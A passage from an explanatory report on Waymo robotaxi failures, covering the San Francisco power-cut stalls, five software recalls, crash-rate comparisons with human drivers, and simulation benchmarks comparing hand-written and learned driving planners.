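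| Incidents in which emergency crews moved cars | At least 4 (Waymo knew of 2) | City records |
| Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 pm to midnight | 42, against 6 the Saturday before | City records |
| Fire department responses that cars obstructed, including the ambulance | 3 | City records |
| Incidents in which cars blocked public transport | 7, with one delay of 41 minutes | City records |

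At most 829 cars made the 1,593 stops, so SFCTA's summary of the hearing is wrong to describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some made for other reasons, such as heavy traffic and erratic driving by other people.

The total is therefore an upper limit on the number of long waits at dark lights. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 signals, so there was at most about one long wait for every four or five crossings. Most crossings evidently went well, and Waymo's rule for dark lights was not generally defective. But Waymo hasn't said how many of the stops happened at dark lights, how long they lasted, or how many its cars make on a normal Saturday. SFMTA's count of reported incidents was seven times that of a week earlier, and the agency thinks even this is too low, because staff were too busy to write everything down.

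Under the 96% figure, a car also counts as a success if it waits ten minutes for an answer and then drives on without anyone retrieving it. If an ambulance was behind the car, the wait may have mattered more than anything the car did afterwards. The city has not said what happened to the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

### Was the mobile network working?

The cars reach their remote assistants over mobile networks, which a power cut can also disrupt. If a car had no connection, more assistants would not have helped it. Smith raised this possibility soon after the outage, but he called it speculation and had not asked Waymo whether its cars can switch between networks.

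In its written answers, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. A complete loss of contact across the affected area also seems unlikely, because assistants were still answering requests, though late. Weak or congested connections in some places could still have made the delays worse. A bystander couldn't have told whether a stopped car was waiting for an assistant or had no signal. Waymo could probably tell by checking its logs for how long each request took to arrive and how long it then waited for a person. The company hasn't published those times, so the network's contribution remains unknown.

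### Waymo's update and its critics

Waymo mainly responded by reducing the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more information about why the lights are dark. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and told the hearing that it was giving its hotline staff more training.

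In the invented example, the queue disappears if requests fall below 10 a minute or if the staff can answer more than 15 a minute. Reducing requests is cheaper than adding assistants, who would have little to do on most days. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar argument in defence of Waymo, saying that the cars could have avoided the jams if the company had let them proceed without the check.

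The drawback is that the cars lose the assistants' check during a blackout, when junctions are crowded and human drivers may not be taking turns. How much this matters depends on how often assistants used to tell a car to wait, a figure Waymo hasn't published either. If they almost always approved the car's plan, the check mostly added delay.

In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called on the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure that companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman thought that robotaxi companies should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

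Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo's incident response manager told the March hearing that the company had wanted passengers to finish their trips. It had also expected the power to return sooner, because the electricity company's estimates were too optimistic.

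The example supports Koopman on timing. In it, a surge of 15 requests a minute leaves 50 unanswered after 10 minutes and 275 after 55. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend service after the real surge began. It also had earlier warnings, since it had known about dark traffic lights since noon and its own facilities had lost power by 3 pm.

Koopman was more worried about an earthquake. The update helps cars interpret dark traffic lights, but it wouldn't help them interpret rubble, broken roads or crowds leaving buildings. Cars in these conditions might all send requests for help at once, and an earthquake could also damage the mobile network. Koopman argued that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle such a situation.

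Smith suggested looking at what a car does while it waits. He has campaigned for a minimum standard for this stopped state, which is called a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't perhaps shouldn't be classed as fully able to handle its own fallback. If the cars could wait somewhere out of the way, a long queue would delay their passengers but wouldn't obstruct an ambulance. At a busy junction, though, a car may have nowhere to pull over.

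### What regulators did

San Francisco held the March hearing, but the state regulates robotaxis and the city has no power to do so. The California Public Utilities Commission asked its questions in January, as part of a wider review of its rules. The commission's first proposed decision from that review, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), appeared in September. It covers matters such as permits and airports, and has no section on outages or stopped cars.

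California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further in April. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. The department had been working on these rules since 2024, so they were not simply a response to the outage.

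The new rules also require companies to report *immobilisations*, and to state whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. But the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a stop in a traffic lane counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A stop does not count if the car waits for advice and then drives on. If the December outage happened again, over 96% of the long stops would be missing from these reports. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats the reports it submits as confidential.

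A state law signed on 30 September 2026 deals more directly with the overloaded staff. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, cites the outage as one of the reasons for the law. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for remote help. They must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify in their own planning. If a failure affects the whole fleet, they must tell local authorities where their cars are.

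These duties begin in July 2028, but two details could weaken them. A company may plan for too few simultaneous sessions if it doesn't anticipate a particular disaster. The law also excuses slow responses when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, which is quite likely in a major earthquake. It can hardly require staff to answer requests they never receive, but the exemption leaves open what the cars should do when they can't reach staff.

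### Later tests in 2026

No comparable power cut seems to have tested Waymo's update by early December 2026. Two other events that year caused problems for many of its cars at once, but neither involved widespread dark traffic signals.

On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery power and blocked traffic for hours. As in the power cut, one event affected many cars at once, but information about a blackout wouldn't have helped them.

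The second event was a storm on 18 November that flooded streets around the Bay Area. Flooded streets have also led Waymo to recall its software. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand, and paused the service at about 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and the water disabled another car. This response was closer to the early suspension that Koopman had recommended, although storms, unlike substation fires, can be forecast.

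Waymo's fleet has grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation. San Francisco now uses digital boundaries to keep Waymo's cars away from large events, because the mayor's office considers the cars reliable in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones.

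## Waymo's recalls over flooded roads, closed lanes and police hand signals

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car had a collision because it didn't wait long enough at a junction, whereas in the San Francisco power cut Waymo's cars had caused trouble by waiting too long. Police officers were directing traffic by hand, and one of them signalled the car to stop, which it did at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car. Once the junction looked clear, the car set off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo gave this account in its filing with NHTSA for recall 26E087, which TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises.

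Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report Waymo filed in May, appears to concern the same collision, although the public version omits the day. According to the report, the crash happened at 8 mph in Austin, Texas, after an officer directed the other car into the junction. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. Waymo wrote only that its car stopped and then proceeded after cross traffic cleared, which sounds like an ordinary misjudged gap. If this is the same collision, Waymo left out the officer's signal to its own car.

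### Why the car needed to remember the signal

The collision happened because the officer disappeared from view while the instruction to stop still applied. Neither condition was a problem alone. The car stopped correctly while the officer was in view. At an ordinary junction, passing traffic often briefly hides someone on the far side, and a driver can then rightly set off when the way is clear.

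The two conditions are also connected, as they were on Flight 447 and in the Cruise collision. An officer usually stops one stream of traffic to let another through, so a car that has been told to wait is more likely to lose sight of the officer behind passing vehicles.

No sensor had failed, so there was no fault to flag to the software. "No officer in view" accurately described what the sensors could detect, but it was wrong as a guide to whether an officer was in charge.

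Suppose a program chooses its action from its current view alone. The view of a clear junction can be the same whether an officer is hidden or absent, so the program must respond the same way in both cases. It will either drive off against the hidden officer's signal or wait unnecessarily at junctions with no officer. More training cannot fix this, because the view doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

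The program therefore has to store something. The simplest version is a single value h, which it updates at each moment t:

- hₜ = 1 if the car detects a signal to stop
- hₜ = 0 if it detects a signal to go
- hₜ = hₜ₋₁ if it detects neither

The car may move only when h is 0. If a passing lorry hides the officer, h stays at 1 and the car stays stopped. Obeying a red traffic light takes less memory because the lamp stays lit for as long as the instruction applies. An officer's gesture may last a second, but drivers have to obey it until someone releases them.

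A stored instruction also needs a way to expire. The officer might walk away when finished, or wave the car on while a lorry blocks the view, and under these three rules the car would wait indefinitely. Designers could add a time limit or have the car ask a remote assistant. The limit would have to be long enough to avoid the original danger but short enough to keep the car from blocking the road. The right length also depends on what the program is storing. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions too readily, whereas Cruise's relied on a misleading last available position.

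Waymo began sending out a software update for hand signals in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. It filed the recall on 19 November. TecnoAndroid attributes the late disclosure partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should handle manual traffic control.

### Five recalls in a year

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and fix it. A Waymo recall usually means a software update, since the company owns the cars and can update them remotely. Its earlier recalls mostly involved physical objects. They followed collisions with a towed vehicle, a utility pole, and gates and chains, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. The five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 involved situations that a driver has to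 interpret.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses (25E084) | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update, completed before the filing |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car entered floodwater | Limits on where and when cars drive, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 cars entered closed areas | Software update and better information about planned closures |
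| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |
| Police hand signals (26E087) | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update, completed before the filing |

The school-bus problem came from a conflict between two sensible responses. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on to clear its path. In one Austin case, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety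 violations*, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down and continued.

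The construction-zone recall followed 13 events on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said that it sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die.

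In the school-bus and flood cases, and perhaps in some of the freeway ones, the software detected the danger but the wrong response took precedence. The designers had therefore anticipated these situations. In the school-bus case, the August release created a conflict between two responses that had previously worked together.

### Problems that returned after a fix

Waymo finished its school-bus update on 17 November 2025. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two weeks later, Austin's school district said the company had just received its 20th citation of the school year. The district had documented 23 violations by the end of January, and Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) adds that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The Atlanta count begins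 before the August release, so that release may not explain all nine.

One of the later Austin cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) concerns a bus picking up children on 12 January. The Waymo car stopped for it and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo's update had changed which response took priority, so it could hardly have prevented a person from giving the car a wrong answer. In the power cut, the assistants answered too late, but a prompt answer can also make a car less safe if it is wrong.

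In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the public notice doesn't give the total number of incidents. Without that total, or the number of buses the cars met before and after the update, "most" doesn't show that the update made no difference. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This suggests that later changes helped, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

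The freeway problems also returned. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June 2026, after an update meant to help the cars recognise and prioritise construction zones better. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury.

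Two incidents in the Bay Area led California to act. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol cars carrying out a *traffic break*, in which officers weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, for example while someone clears debris ahead.

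On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A department spokesperson called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, according to the department, the cars kept doing so despite corrective actions and restrictions. The ban has no end date, and The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that Waymo must demonstrate effective corrective action before it can return. The company then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too.

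It is harder to tell whether the June update reduced the rate of such incidents. There were 13 before it and 11 after, but Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period. The incidents were also clustered, with the first 13 falling on three days. Seven identical cars that meet the same confusing row of cones are likely to make the same mistake, so those 13 incidents are closer to three independent observations than to 13. A few months without incidents after an update would therefore be weak evidence that it had worked.

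### Endless repairs or normal learning?

The recalls could mean that Waymo is fixing its cars for one situation at a time and will never finish. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes driving as a social activity in which people improvise order when the usual rules don't apply. He asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if the police direct it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Waymo could no more list every question like these than MYCIN's builders could list every exception to a rule.

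Hogan is optimistic, however, and expects the cars to learn "recall by recall". Similarly, a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* calls the two November filings "standard steps" in refining the technology as the company expands into more complex environments.

The size of the fleet supports this view. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would meet a situation that arises once in 10 million miles about every five weeks. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 770 years. Once Waymo has fixed a problem, it can update every car, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn from their own experience.

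More cars on the road will encounter more rare situations even if each car becomes safer, so a growing number of recalls is not evidence that the system is getting worse. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet there grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile fell.

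Waymo could test whether its fleet is running out of new types of error by using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose engineers sort 200 errors by type and find that 30 types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next error belongs to a new type is then about 30/200, or 15%. This chance should fall over time if the fleet is running out of new types, and stay high if the supply is practically endless. Nobody outside the company can do this calculation, because five recalls are too few and include only the problems that Waymo judged serious enough to report.

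The repeated failures are better evidence than the number of recalls. A cone, a ramp-closure sign and a line of patrol cars all mean that someone has closed part of the road. A driver who understands this can handle all three, as well as a form of closure they have never seen. Waymo's June update dealt with construction zones, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. This suggests that the company is fixing particular cases faster than it is teaching its cars to understand closed roads in general. The lack of school-bus citations since March is evidence against this, as is the fact that none of the five later recalls concerns a pole, a gate or a towed vehicle.

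An update meant to improve the cars can also introduce faults. Waymo says the school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release. To make sure the cars still handle old situations correctly, a developer has to retest all of them with every new version of the software.

### Fewer crashes overall

Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers mentions alongside the November recalls. In 2025 the company told CBS that it had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. Its cars could achieve these figures and still have serious weaknesses in unusual situations.

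Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, two of them in unusual situations such as closed lanes. If a robotaxi has 90% fewer crashes than people in ordinary traffic but five times as many in the unusual situations, it would have 9.8 ordinary crashes and 10 unusual ones over the same distance, about 80% fewer in total. But about half of its crashes would happen in situations that account for only 2% of the human total.

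Waymo compares the number of crashes its driverless cars have per mile with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, which relies mainly on police records. But robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report theirs to the police. Researchers therefore have to estimate how many human crashes are missing from police records, or decide which robotaxi crashes a person would have reported. This matters less for serious crashes, because few of those go unreported.

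Critics also object to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars without automatic braking, so a robotaxi could be safer than average and still less safe than a careful, sober driver in a new car. Waymo's own researchers produce most of the comparisons, although they have published their methods and much of their data.

Philip Koopman has long argued that robotaxi companies need far more miles before they can make claims about deaths. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. At that rate, even 200 million miles would produce only two or three deaths, so one or two bad crashes could change the result.

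Assumptions matter even more when Waymo estimates what a person would have done in a particular crash. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The model estimates how quickly a person would have braked, but it takes as given the situation just before the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, since other children and a crossing guard were nearby, along with a line of cars that could hide someone. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools at drop-off times. Koopman made a similar point about Cruise's robotaxi, which had accelerated while a pedestrian was still in the crosswalk.

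Most of the events behind the recalls don't count in a crash comparison. Waymo knew of no collision caused by its school-bus defect, and none of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused one. Even in a construction zone, the cars might have avoided hitting anyone, because they could still detect people and brake. But workers in a closed lane rely on drivers staying out of it, and a near miss there isn't counted in the crash rate. Human drivers are also a poor standard here, since the NTSB found that six vehicles passed the stopped bus in the January case in Austin, and only one was Waymo's.

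### Keeping cars away from the problem

Waymo first responded to the problems with floods and closed lanes by narrowing its cars' operating domain. On the day of the San Antonio incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In November it removed freeways from the domain altogether.

Restricting where cars can drive is a quick remedy that doesn't depend on the software recognising the danger. A car that never enters a freeway cannot drive into a closed freeway lane, even if its software misinterprets the cones. Regulators can also check the restriction easily. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) notes that rules from April 2026 let California's DMV restrict part of a company's operations. In 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits completely, whereas Waymo's cars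 could continue on city streets.

But keeping cars away from danger requires knowing in advance where it will be. A weather forecast can warn of a flood, and road authorities publish planned construction work. After the spring incidents, Waymo used such information to keep cars out of planned construction zones. Such information would not help with a traffic break, which officers may begin within minutes of finding debris on the road. If the forecast or closure notice is missing or wrong, a car can still enter a situation it was meant to avoid and may have no good response, like the car that blocked a flooded junction in the November storm.

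Much of the disruption falls on passengers. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* expects the loss of freeway access in California to affect routes, journey times and how Waymo's prices compare with those of Lyft and Uber. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow cross-city journeys before the cars could use freeways. The effect on safety is less clear. American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, at least with human drivers, and a car that avoids them passes more junctions and pedestrians.

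Narrowing the domain also slows learning, because cars that stay off freeways don't encounter closed freeway lanes. Waymo may continue freeway tests outside California with human safety drivers. These tests would provide some of the missing experience, but when a safety driver takes over early, they may not show what the car would have done next.

Waymo could not easily have used the same remedy for police hand signals. Officers may start directing traffic at a junction after a crash, during a power cut or outside a stadium, often without warning. Excluding every junction where an officer might appear would rule out most of the city, so the software has to handle the signals. Waymo's report on the Austin collision lists the car as within its operating domain at the time.

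## Hand-written and learned driving planners on rare situations

Waymo's cars use both written rules and learned behaviour, so its recalls can't show whether written rules are more brittle. Researchers can compare the two more directly in simulation, by putting different planners through identical situations. A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path and speed after other software has worked out what is around it.

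Many of these comparisons use nuPlan, a simulator built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each 15-second scene starts from a real recording, and the planner then drives the simulated car. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car by following a simple rule. nuPlan scores the planner on each scene from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, and the score is usually zero if the planner causes a collision.

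### How PDM-Closed drives

The winner of nuPlan's 2023 competition relied mainly on hand-written rules. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry, which beat 24 other teams by combining a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with a learned network. The network adjusted only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which earned points for predicting what a human driver would do but didn't change how the car drove.

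PDM-Closed builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep. The maximum acceleration is a, and δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. On an empty road at low speed, both fractions are close to zero and the car accelerates at nearly a. As s shrinks towards s*, the last term cancels the 1 and the car stops accelerating or brakes.

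At the start of a scene, PDM-Closed searches the map for a route and takes the centre line of its lanes as the path to follow. Ten times a second, it then does the following:

1. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
2. It uses IDM to generate 15 candidates, with five target speeds between 20% and 100% of the speed limit, each on the centre line or one metre to either side.
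3. It simulates the next four seconds of each candidate.
4. It scores the candidates for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
5. If even the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic on Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes. Plain IDM scored 77, and the best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested scored 72.

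These results probably overstate how well the rule-based planners perform. PDM-Closed scores its candidates with a function very close to nuPlan's own scoring function. The simulated traffic also follows IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the benchmark, acknowledges that this may give IDM planners an unfair advantage. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with more realistic learned drivers, the rule-based planners' scores fell and the learned planners' scores rose.

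### From ordinary traffic to blocked lanes

Val14 also contains few rare situations. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 scenes where PDM-Closed scored below 60 and found that faults in the simulation, such as objects suddenly appearing in front of the car, caused 28 of the low scores. They therefore built a harder test, interPlan, by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenes.

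The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. The car meets a construction zone, crashed cars, jaywalkers, a parked car it can squeeze past, or a parked car it must overtake through the oncoming lane. The other three types require lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. None of the planners trained on these scenes.

The last column below averages the published scores for the five types that don't require a lane change to reach the destination.

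| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | interPlan without the lane-change scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92 | 42 | 30 |
| IDM | Written | 77 | 31 | 13 |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | Written | 75 | 31 | 17 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 18 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 23 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 10 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 0 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 0 |
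| Llama-7B with PDM-Closed | Language model and written | Not reported | 53 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | Language model | Not reported | 22 | 0 |

Every planner scored on both Val14 and interPlan did much worse on interPlan. The hand-written planners kept 40% to 46% of their Val14 scores and the learned ones kept 8% to 46%, so the rules were no more brittle than the learned behaviour. The rules did not cover crashed cars, and the learned planners' training data lacked them too, because crashed cars hardly ever appear in recorded driving.

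The overall scores overstate how well the hand-written rules worked. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes and never reached the required lane, yet it scored 62 in each lane-change type for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. More than half of its total came from those scenes. In the other 50 scenes, it beat PDM-Open, a small learned network that ignores other vehicles, by only seven points. PDM-Open passed one parked car by accident, because it failed to follow the curve of its lane.

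The planners also failed in different ways. PDM-Closed had no collisions in the lane-change scenes, whereas Urban Driver avoided collisions in only 47% of them. Giving IDM a lane-change rule got it into the correct lane 52% of the time, but it then had collisions in 20% of these scenes. Some happened because it wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake.

The language models did best when a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, did the driving. When GPT-3.5 had to write out the path itself, it drove straight ahead. Llama-7B instead chose a manoeuvre once a second from a short list, such as merging left or overtaking, and PDM-Closed carried it out. However, the model often switched between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current language models could do.

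### Stopped behind a crash

In a version of the crash scene with invented measurements, crashed cars block the middle three metres of a lane. The planner's car is two metres wide, and the next lane is empty.

PDM-Closed treats the nearest crashed car as the vehicle ahead. As the gap s shrinks, the (s*/s)² term grows and the car brakes smoothly. Once it has stopped, v is zero and the formula becomes:

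acceleration = a × [1 − (s*/s)²]

This is zero when s equals s*, which at a standstill is a fixed minimum gap, for example two metres. The formula no longer includes the target speed, so all five target speeds give the same result. Moving sideways doesn't help, because the car would have to move 2.5 metres from the centre line to clear the wreck and PDM-Closed tries only one metre. A tenth of a second later, it repeats the calculation with the same numbers, so it will stay there until somebody removes the crashed cars.

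The planner failed because its rules depend on a stationary vehicle ahead eventually moving. This is true in a queue at a red light, where the car should stop in the same way. The simulator's data could distinguish a crash from a queue, because the outlines of the crashed cars overlap, but no rule uses the overlap. In the Austin collision, by contrast, the car's current view didn't contain the information it needed.

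Recognising the crash would not have been enough. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAD-LAD* that PDM-Closed works out its paths only once, at the start of the scene. If an obstacle later blocks those paths, the planner cannot add one through the next lane.

interPlan gives this stop a zero, the same score as for hitting the wreck. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) identifies a related weakness in measures based on reaching a goal: if a gap is too narrow to drive through, a correct stop in front of it looks the same as a failure. In this scene the car could have got past, so the stop is a real failure, but it would usually do less harm than a collision.

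### Better rules and better practice

Ghosh and colleagues built a planner called RAD that fixes many of these weaknesses. It recalculates its paths at every step and considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones. It also favours paths that end nearer the destination. If it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving against traffic or outside the permitted area. RAD scored 72 on interPlan, against 42 for PDM-Closed, and its Val14 score stayed at about 92. Their learned planner, LAD, which uses a small language model, scored 40 on interPlan.

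RAD's developers conclude that many supposedly difficult scenes mainly tested abilities that PDM-Closed lacked. This is strong evidence that written rules can handle a blocked lane. It is weaker evidence about how they handle surprises, because interPlan had been public for nearly two years and the developers had tested some of RAD's rules on other interPlan scenes. A blocked lane was by then a known problem, as cholera would have been for anyone revising MYCIN after reading McCarthy. RAD also borrows typical manoeuvres from recorded human driving, so its responses aren't all hand-written.

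The same objection applies to learned planners trained on situations like those in the test. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a planner trained in simulation among traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and attributes the planner's gain on interPlan to this training.

Other learned planners have had narrower practice. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained one by self-play, in which the same program controls every car and earns rewards for reaching its goals without crashing. They compared it with PDM-Closed on 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 chosen for their complicated interactions, such as merges and blocked lanes. With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scored 64 to the learned planner's 59 in the random scenes, but the learned planner scored 47 to PDM-Closed's 24 in the complicated ones. PDM-Closed led in the random scenes and the learned planner in the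 complicated ones with all eight kinds of simulated traffic. The scenes did not include traffic lights or stop signs, which are relatively easy to write rules for.

The self-play planner caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars and didn't steadily improve with more training. It had learned to rely on how its training partners drove. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports similar problems in other self-play planners, which relied too much on other vehicles' cooperation and ignored stop signs.

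The training method can matter as much as the choice between rules and learning. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested planners on unfamiliar data, on errors in the car's movements, and on both together. Planners that had learned by imitating human drivers could not recover as the errors accumulated. The rule-based PDM-Closed did better because its lane-following rules kept correcting the car's position. CaRL, which had learned by trial and error, was the most robust, and its advantage was even larger when both problems were present.

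### Letting rules and learning check each other

A hybrid can let a learned model take over when the rules produce no acceptable option. In Distelzweig and colleagues' version, PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its candidates score zero because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The self-play planner then suggests several actions, and a hand-written scoring function picks one. This raised PDM-Closed's score from 24 to 48 in the complicated scenes with IDM traffic, but by less than two points on interPlan.

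Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, instead used rules to choose between paths from two planners. At every step, PDM-Closed and a mainly learned planner called FlowDrive* each propose a path. A written check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula chooses between those that remain. If neither path passes the check, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

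In interPlan's crash scenes, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each scored zero, but Mosaic, which combines them, scored 29.8. Mosaic can switch planners at every step, so presumably one can start a manoeuvre and the other can finish it. However, the score comes from only ten scenes and could reflect success in just three or four of them.

The table compares some of these systems. All the scores are for reactive traffic.

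| System | Who chooses the path | Val14 | interPlan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
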